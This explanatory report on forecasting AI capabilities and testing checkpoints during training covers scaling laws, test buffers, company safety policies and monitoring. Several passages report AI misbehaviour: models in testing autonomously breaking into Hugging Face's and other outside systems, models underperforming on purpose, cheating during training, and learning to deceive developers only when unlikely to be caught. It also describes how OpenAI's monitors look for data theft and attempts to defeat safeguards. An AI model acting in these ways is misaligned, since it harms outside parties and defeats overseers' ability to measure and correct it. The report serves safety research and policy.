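Test accuracy jumps in the third phase, after the network has learned the method. Signs of the coming jump were measurable earlier, but the researchers knew what to measure only because they had analyzed how the finished network worked.

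In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether such signs could work as an alarm during a run. The ability was induction. If "Mira Quill" appeared earlier in a text and "Mira" appears again, the model should predict "Quill". Before a network can do this, it usually develops an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small networks that could learn induction and 15 that could not, either because their data contained no repetition or they had too few layers. An alarm based on the attention head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run, while one based on the training loss gave only 50 steps.

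Howe then invented a language in which the same attention head was useful for something else. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could never appear. Also requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. The same attention head also appeared first in Pythia and OLMo models, but Howe limits the result to small models and to named abilities with known precursors.

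Grokking of the original kind may not be common in large-scale pre-training. Du and colleagues note that large models usually underfit their data overall, meaning they still have more to learn from it, whereas a grokking network has already memorised its examples. They add that a model could master some patterns, such as addition, well before the rest. The clearest sudden change in Pythia, the appearance of induction, also comes very early. Howe found that it occurred at about 2.1 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, in all five runs examined.

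Late jumps in useful skills may be more likely in reinforcement learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model with four billion parameters on a family of programming puzzles written in a format they had invented. At first the model solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. It couldn't learn from pass-or-fail rewards, because no attempt earned one. The researchers then gave partial credit for a while and switched back to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

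*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of this pattern. On a long task, almost all the early rewards come from lucky guesses, which carry little information about how to do better. Once the model sometimes completes the task properly, the rewards start to reinforce the right method and progress is fast. This is a problem for testers, because the success rate can stay at zero until shortly before the model masters the task.

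### From harmless to dangerous in one run

Those experiments each used one narrow family of tasks, whether puzzles, additions or repeated sequences. Broad measures of ability have risen much more smoothly, except where developers made changes themselves. One likely reason is that a broad measure averages over many skills that models learn at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) supports this explanation. It split a language model's smooth loss curves into components and found sudden changes in how the model learned particular grammatical constructions.

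For a model to become superior to all humans in all domains within two months, as in Yampolskiy's example, a great many skills would have to improve sharply at nearly the same time. Nothing like that happened in any of these runs. AlphaZero comes closest in speed, but it had a perfect measure of success and could generate unlimited practice. A general-purpose system has neither for most of what people fear it might do.

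A sudden leap in one dangerous skill requires much less than a leap in every ability at once. A model might already know enough to attack a company's network and fail only because it makes a mistake every 20 steps. R1-Zero shows that a comparatively cheap training run can turn a weak performer into a strong one on hard multi-step problems. If AIME had been a test of hacking, a developer who relied on the score from before the run would have badly underestimated the model by the end of it. A leap like this seems quite likely to happen sooner or later, and a developer could catch it by testing checkpoints for the skill. The case for a sudden leap in everything at once is still speculative, although the evidence against it comes largely from models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

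## Forecasting what a training run will produce

A large training run costs too much to repeat with different settings, so developers have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to forecast its result. They develop their methods on small models and need to predict how those methods will perform at full size. They usually forecast the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, and then use that forecast to predict scores on tasks.

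### From small runs to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train several small models with the method planned for the large one, each with a different amount of computation.
2. Measure each model's final loss on text that it did not train on.
3. Fit the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the computation.
4. Use the curve to find the loss at the amount of computation planned for the large run.
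5. Convert that loss into a task score, using the relation between loss and score in the small models.

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict every word of a text.

In an invented example, three small runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, end with losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. If each further tenfold increase also brings 0.8 times the previous fall, the curve is L = 2C^(−0.097) + 1.5, where L is the loss and C is the computation as a multiple of the smallest run's. A run with 10,000 times the computation of the largest of the three should end with a loss of about 2.02.

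Now suppose the task is a multiple-choice exam with four options. Models score 25% by guessing until their loss falls to 2.2, and then gain 10 percentage points for each further fall of 0.1. The large model should score about 43%. But all three small models are still guessing, so the developer cannot tell from their scores where the improvement starts. If it started at 2.0 instead, the large model would be guessing too. The developer therefore cannot predict the large model's score from these results, even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

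### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one such forecast. The engineers fitted the curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and measured loss on company code that they had kept out of the training data. They made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using its partial results, and it accurately predicted the final loss.

They also forecast part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation. For each problem they estimated the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and fitted

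−average(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts is still nearly useless, but it is clearly ahead of one that succeeds once in 1,000.

OpenAI met a small part of Yampolskiy's demand for forecasts registered in advance. OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, using only information available before the run. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

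The method can forecast how fast a weak ability will grow, but it works only if every small model solves each problem at least once in a large number of attempts.

Extending a clear trend can still produce a wrong forecast. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, which suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some abilities remained hard to predict. It planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same.

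### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty of predicting scores on multiple-choice tests to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 chooses correctly if it gives each of three wrong answers 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 0.6. To forecast the score, a developer has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change as well as that of the right one.

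The researchers measured how much this matters on 12 benchmarks and five families of models. On one set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they instead measured the right answer's probability as a share of the total for the listed options, the proportion of questions with a correlation that high fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

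Wrong answers also generally became more probable with more computation, but the amounts varied enormously. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question separately, though they do not know if that would be accurate enough.

Other irregularities are also common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

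Some of this is due to how people run the experiments. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar. A study with a wider range of losses found a clearer trend. CommonsenseQA gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices. The 39% therefore describes one set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may improve on it. But a developer can't assume that a task will show a predictable trend just because it did in someone else's experiments.

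The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when it was measured on computer code.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result: loss corresponds to ability even across changes in model size or architecture, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. A developer who improves the data between the small runs and the large one can no longer rely on that result.

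Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task, but a forecast of the average is little help to a safety tester who cares about one skill. The study that supplied the 46 tasks found clearer trends when it combined the results of dozens of benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues' forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent also relied on a few broad factors shared by many benchmarks.

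### Bringing an ability out early

A developer can sometimes forecast an ability that a model does not yet show. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training a weak model on examples of a task makes it start beating chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in its development, than it would with an ordinary prompt. More examples move the starting point further. The researchers fitted

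E(D) = k(log D)^α + m

where E is the loss at which models start to beat chance, D is the number of examples, and k, α and m are constants. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

Suppose models start to beat chance at a loss of 2.6 after training on 4,096 examples, at 2.5 after 1,024 and at 2.4 after 256. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the required loss by 0.1, so with four examples in a prompt, the ability should appear at about 2.1. A developer whose model has reached 2.3 can therefore predict the ability, even though the model still fails when given only the prompt.

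Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, using checkpoints of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They predicted the starting point to within 0.1 of the true loss on all four, and much more closely in many cases. This is less precise than it sounds, because lowering the loss by 0.1 at the end of the invented run above takes about six times as much computation. In some cases, they could predict the ability from models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed for it to appear.

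A developer could use this method during a run, because a checkpoint a quarter of the way through has used about a quarter of the computation. In Yampolskiy's example, a model becomes dangerous two months into a nine-month run. If the method worked as well as in Snell and colleagues' best cases, a forecast made at two weeks would extend to that point. But the developer would first have to choose the dangerous task and collect examples of it, often several hundred.

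### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The curve for pre-training loss does not predict the later gains from reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues developed their S-shaped curve to predict those gains, using experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Besides the run described earlier, they trained a larger model for 50,000 GPU-hours. Scores on AIME 2024, which was not in the training data, also followed a consistent trend.

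The curve separates how fast a model improves from how good it can eventually become. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that longer answers and larger batches of training examples raise the ceiling but slow early progress. Suppose two training methods both start at 20%. One has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain in 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and needs 30,000. With the curve's steepness set to 1, their scores would be:

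| GPU-hours | Method with the 60% ceiling | Method with the 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 66% |

Anyone who compared the scores at 10,000 GPU-hours would expect the wrong method to win. Fitting a curve to the scores can avoid this mistake if they have already begun to level off.

Extrapolating from earlier results would not have predicted the jump in performance on Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles, because a curve fitted to the long flat stretch before it would have predicted more failure. Developers also need a new forecast if they change the training method partway through, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

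### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

People outside the companies can't train small versions of next year's models, so they extrapolate trends across models that are already public. One popular measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20%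 chance on more than about 40.

By 5 March Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. But the model had solved, in at least some attempts, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

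Her forecasts for 2025, by contrast, had been too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. About a week after she made her forecast, OpenAI announced a model that raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%. So a trend that predicts a year of progress fairly well can still fail to predict what the next model will do.

METR published new figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is well above Cotra's January median, at the edge of her original range,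 and well below her revised guess.

The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, whereas Cotra's March guess was about software tasks like those in the old set. The year also had six weeks left, enough to add about 30% at the reported rate.

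The human times behind the figures are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 40-hour result, that gives a range of 17 to 92 hours, which includes Cotra's first median and comes close to her second.

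The doubling time is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It also accounts for most of the error in the January forecast. Starting from five hours, a year of doubling every six months gives 20 hours, while a year of doubling every 3.6 months gives about 50. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier METR update, had already estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It also forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but there is no sign of this so far in METR's November figures.

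A forecaster therefore has to decide which past period to extrapolate from, and progress may now be speeding up. In November METR also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely. If it is right, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will tend to be too low.

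Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in earlier years may have been easier to achieve for this reason, which makes it a poor basis for forecasting performance on longer tasks.

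A time horizon also depends on the kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own research. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence against the forecasts. The gap may mainly show that everyday research is messier than a benchmark, but the longer estimates would still badly mislead someone who wants to know what a model will do inside a company.

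### How much of the first premise survives

Yampolskiy's first premise is that nobody can forecast the abilities a training run will produce. The published results suggest that this depends heavily on what one tries to forecast:

| Forecast | Increase in computation covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (OpenAI) | 10,000 times | Small models trained by the same method |
| Success on selected programming problems (OpenAI) | 1,000 times | Small models that sometimes solved each problem |
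| The point at which a known ability appears (Snell and colleagues) | Up to 4 times, in some cases | Examples of the task for fine-tuning |
| Scores late in reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | 2 times | The first half of the same run |

Developers can forecast average loss very well and some combined scores fairly well. Loss is the least useful forecast for safety, because nobody can tell from a loss of 2.02 whether the model can plan a cyberattack. It is much harder to forecast a particular ability that small models lack, and none of these methods can predict an ability that nobody has named.

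The premise is therefore true of a complete list of abilities, which is what Yampolskiy asks for, but false of abilities in general. In his nine-month example, a developer who had written down a forecast would have a clear reason to stop at the first checkpoint whose broad scores far exceeded it. But a single dangerous skill could improve just as sharply while the loss and the average scores stayed where the developer expected.

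## Testing at intervals during a training run

To catch a dangerous skill that nobody forecast, a developer has to test for it during the training run. Engineers already save checkpoints, which testers can use. Deciding how often to test is harder, because the model keeps improving between tests.

### Preparing a checkpoint

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters and whatever else the engineers need to restart the run, such as its position in the training data. Testers need only the parameters, which take up about two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each.

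A model halfway through pre-training is awkward to test because it has only learned to continue text. If a tester types in an exam question, the model may write another exam question instead of an answer. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that benchmark results may not be informative before fine-tuning. Testers therefore fine-tune a copy of the model first. In a 2025 policy excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic committed to at least basic fine-tuning to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse fewer requests.

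Testing a fine-tuned checkpoint may still not show what the finished model will be able to do. OLMo 2's score on writing practical instructions more than doubled during mid-training. A tester who fine-tuned the last checkpoint from pre-training could have missed most of that rise, unless the fine-tuning produced a similar gain.

### Cheap tests and slow tests

Some tests cost almost nothing, and others take weeks of experts' time. The Frontier Model Forum describes roughly these levels:

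| Test | Time needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | Very little | Whether general progress matches the forecast |
| Automated benchmarks | Days | Whether the model is well ahead of one that testers have already examined |
| Expert tests of particular skills | A few days to a couple of weeks | Whether the model has a skill that attackers usually lack |
| Simulated attacks and trials with volunteers | Longer, at much greater expense | How much the model would help in something close to a real attack |

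Developers can run quick tests often and use the results to decide when to start slower ones. If a model's biology scores suddenly jump, for example, experts can check whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests giving partial credit on hard tasks. A surprisingly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

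When to run a slow test depends on the danger it checks for. A test shortly before release may be early enough if the danger is misuse by amateurs, but not if the model can deceive its testers or a hostile government would want to steal it.

### How large a buffer to leave

Because a model improves between tests, a developer has to act at a score lower than the one thought dangerous. The difference between the two scores is the buffer.

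Suppose a model's score rises by *a* points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data. If the developer tests the model each time effective compute has grown by a factor of *k*, the score can rise unseen by up to

a × log₁₀(k)

With a = 20 and k = 4, that is 12 points. People also find better prompts and tools for a model after its developer has tested it. If these are worth as much as a fivefold increase in compute, they add another 20 × log₁₀(5), or 14 points. The buffer is then 26 points in total, so a developer who considers a score of 70 dangerous should act at 44. A model that scored 43 in one test could reach 55 just before the next, and 69 once its users had better prompts and tools.

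Testing more often reduces the 12 points but not the 14, which depend on what other people will discover. The developer also has to estimate *a* from earlier models or from earlier in the run.

In practice, buffers have been less exact. Anthropic's first safety policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, which would be about 16 points in this example. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but expected it might need proper predictions later.

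### The nine-month run

If the developer in Yampolskiy's nine-month example uses computation at a constant rate, a schedule that starts on day 1 and tests at each fourfold increase in computation would have tests on days 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Three of the five tests fall in the first 16 days, and the later ones are months apart. Computation grows by a factor of 4.5 from month two, when the model becomes dangerous, to month nine, so a developer who tests at month two would test only once more, at month eight, before the run ends.

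More frequent tests would shorten the gaps:

| Test after each increase of | Points unseen between tests (a = 20) | Tests after month two | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 times | 6 | 2 | 4 months |
| 1.5 times | 3.5 | 3 | 2.3 months |
| 1.25 times | 2 | 6 | 1.5 months |

Under the formula, a six-month gap between tests is no worse than the gap between day 1 and day 4, because the model's gains slow over time. It would gain about 36 points in its first two months and only 13 in the next seven. For the same reason, results from slow tests would not go out of date very fast. If experts took two weeks to test a checkpoint from month two, the model would gain about two points while they worked, compared with half a point at month eight.

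A fourfold schedule would work fairly well in Yampolskiy's example, because the test on day 64 would come just after the leap. But if the leap came on day 65, the next test would be more than six months away.

Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, recommends the opposite spacing, with automated tests run more and more often as a training run approaches the level of the best existing model. Training would stop automatically if the tests detected a sudden jump in ability. This makes sense if the main worry is a jump beyond what existing models can do, since a fourfold schedule provides the fewest tests there. Hillebrandt also suggests trying any new algorithm or data set with much less computation first, because its effect is harder to predict than that of adding chips.

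### When the formula underestimates

The formula assumes that ability rises steadily with effective compute. Some of the small models described earlier acquired a skill between two neighbouring checkpoints, which the formula would not have predicted.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because it can add a lot of ability with little computation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on a mathematics competition using 3.75% as much computation as its pre-training. With a = 20, the formula would have predicted a gain of 0.3 points, and a fourfold schedule would not have required a test. Effective compute is meant to account for better methods, but a developer usually has to test the resulting model to find out how much a method helps. It therefore makes more sense to schedule tests during reinforcement learning by training steps, as Khatri and colleagues did.

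A company can also improve a model without a large training run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives this as a reason for more frequent testing. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model was also due for another assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques, because Anthropic had no good way to convert those improvements into effective compute.

A fixed interval gives less protection when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, and 81-fold if the pace doubles. Over six months, it would grow threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at the faster one. With a = 20, the unseen gain would rise from about 10 points to 19. If METR is right about the recent speed-up at Anthropic, the company would have to test about twice as often to keep the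 same buffer.

### Tests that miss the danger

The formula also assumes that every test finds whatever ability is there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when tests sometimes miss it. They put all dangers on a single scale and took the developer's estimate to be the highest level any test had detected. They assumed that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

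If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that nobody has noticed a system crossing a danger threshold is

e^(−r × d)

where *r* is the rate at which the tests detect ability and *d* is how far the system has gone past the threshold. At r = 0.5, a system one unit past the threshold has a 61% chance of going unnoticed. At five units past, the chance is 8%.

In their simulations, ability rose by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold was 5. Tests with four times the detection rate reduced the average delay in noticing the crossing from 1.5 steps to 0.5. The researchers then made the tests much weaker above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources to build harder ones. For the less sensitive of the two kinds of test, this raised the chance of missing the crossing altogether from just under 0.1 to 0.4. The average delay fell from 1.5 to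 1.27 steps, but only because the average leaves out crossings that nobody detects.

When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the point where the tests became weak, the chance of missing the crossing exceeded 80% even in the better scenario. Developers therefore need sensitive tests for abilities well beyond their threshold, which give them another chance to notice a crossing they missed. But testing only for extreme abilities doesn't work, because the developer has little idea how close the system is to the threshold until it has crossed it.

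These numbers are illustrative, because the researchers chose the detection rates instead of measuring them, and real dangers do not all fit on one scale. The model is still a useful correction to the buffer formula, since a developer whose tests tend to detect an ability ten points late needs a buffer ten points larger.

### Company schedules

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first, including in the middle of a training run. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, but the change also shows that a company can loosen a voluntary schedule when it becomes inconvenient.

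By 2025, a full assessment depended on a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. The phrase meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, as judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated improvements.

Under Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that it considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. If it decides between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision. The model may have acquired the ability earlier. These rules apply to models that the company has deployed, at least internally, so they may not cover a checkpoint that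 nobody uses yet.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of ability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company chooses a suitable checkpoint to assess. This makes testing depend heavily on the forecast, which is least reliable for the kind of unexpected skill that a checkpoint test might catch. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is looser still, stating only that risk assessment "may take place" during development.

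In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the buffer described above. The company sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it can test more often or change the thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer. It carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. For later versions, it examines checkpoints at the end of post-training to decide whether the model has changed enough to need another assessment.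 If a model sets off an alert but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the company's response may include adjusting the threshold. This could correct a badly chosen threshold, but it could also be used to explain away a warning.

Some other companies set clearer schedules. METR found in December 2025 that nine of 12 published policies addressed when to test. Microsoft runs its preliminary tests during pre-training, after pre-training and before release, and at least every six months to catch later improvements. The Korean company Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

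### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they can define by time, training computation or stage of development. They must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and may continue developing or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. For their most capable models on the market, they also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

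The code therefore applies during a training run, but it largely lets the company choose the trigger points. A company could choose a fourfold schedule, with the long gap at the end of the nine-month run.

California's Senate Bill 53 concentrates on disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This provision makes it harder to keep a worrying result secret, but it doesn't specify how often a company should test a model that is still in training. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes New York's RAISE Act as also building on company safety frameworks.

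### Harm before release

Most of these rules treat release as the main deadline. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the models acted autonomously. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

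A decision not to release these models would have come too late to prevent the break-ins. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, said afterwards that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The incidents support the warnings from METR and from Barnett and Thiergart that a model can do damage before the public uses it.

Frequent testing can also increase the risk of an accident. A realistic hacking test gives a model tools, a goal and some reason to attack, so each extra test adds risk unless the test environment is secure. A developer could start with tests that don't let the model take any actions and run realistic ones only in a well-isolated environment.

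Testing before release changed OpenAI's plans that summer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones. The company gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons.

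Checkpoint testing is meant to make this kind of response possible. The response is only partly reassuring, because the tests came after the break-in and showed that Astra might already have reached the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A well-sized buffer should provide a warning earlier than that.

### Watching a run as it happens

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often with tools, and a developer can also inspect these attempts while training continues. Pre-training produces little behaviour to inspect.

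OpenAI now uses several layers of automated monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

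OpenAI's earlier monitoring left out some runs in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its model Sol. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), it said it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

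This weakens Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can assess a system without stopping it from learning. Developers can monitor at least this stage of training as it happens, and the share of training tasks the model solves continuously measures some of its abilities. But monitoring can miss abilities the model doesn't use during training. A model that spends a month solving mathematics problems may become better at hacking without ever trying to hack anything, and only a separate test would reveal the improvement.

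### Outside assessments of a whole run

The company that trains the model does nearly all of this testing and monitoring. Some evaluators, including Hobbhahn, want outsiders involved during training instead of just before release. The outsiders could carry out a "training-run assessment", which examines how a model developed as well as what it can do at the end.

The simplest version would use only checkpoints. Outsiders could test these directly, or send the developer tests to run and then look at the results. With more access, they could read the training data and the records of what the model did during reinforcement learning. They could also review the developer's decisions, such as how it responded when it noticed the model cheating.

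The strongest reason to test at intervals is that a model may have hidden aims. A model that is just learning to mislead its developers will probably do it clumsily, and may spell out its plan in its written reasoning. Further training penalises the deception that developers notice. The model may then stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them only when it is unlikely to be caught. Both outcomes could look the same in a test of the finished model, but testing a series of checkpoints might show the deception appearing and then disappearing from view.

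A developer can cause this problem without meaning to. Suppose it finds alarming passages in a model's reasoning and trains the model on examples of more pleasant reasoning. The passages may disappear while their cause remains. Someone who sees only the final model couldn't tell how many times the developer had done this.

It is uncertain how much assessments during training would add, because nobody has yet found a fully trained model that hides a stable set of dangerous aims. They are also less necessary for measuring ability, since the finished model's ability is usually what matters. But if the finished model is so capable that even testing it would be dangerous, its earlier, weaker checkpoints may be the only ones that are safe to test.

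The main practical obstacle is secrecy. Outsiders could work on the company's own computers, with limits on how much data they can copy, but this would not protect a training method that someone can remember and describe in a sentence. A company could begin by sharing an old training run, or a short stretch of a current one. Testing could happen alongside training without delaying the release, whereas testing the finished model can delay it. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test finished models.

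## Building harder tests in time

Extra weeks of testing help only if the testers have tasks that the model might fail. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends, a little information from Anthropic, and mistakes the model made, such as choosing poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit from tests alone, and it had none ready.

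A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Any test scored as a percentage eventually saturates. METR's time horizon has no maximum, because someone can always write a longer task, but METR has had trouble writing longer tasks fast enough.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs four hours and another nine, the task counts as six hours long. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

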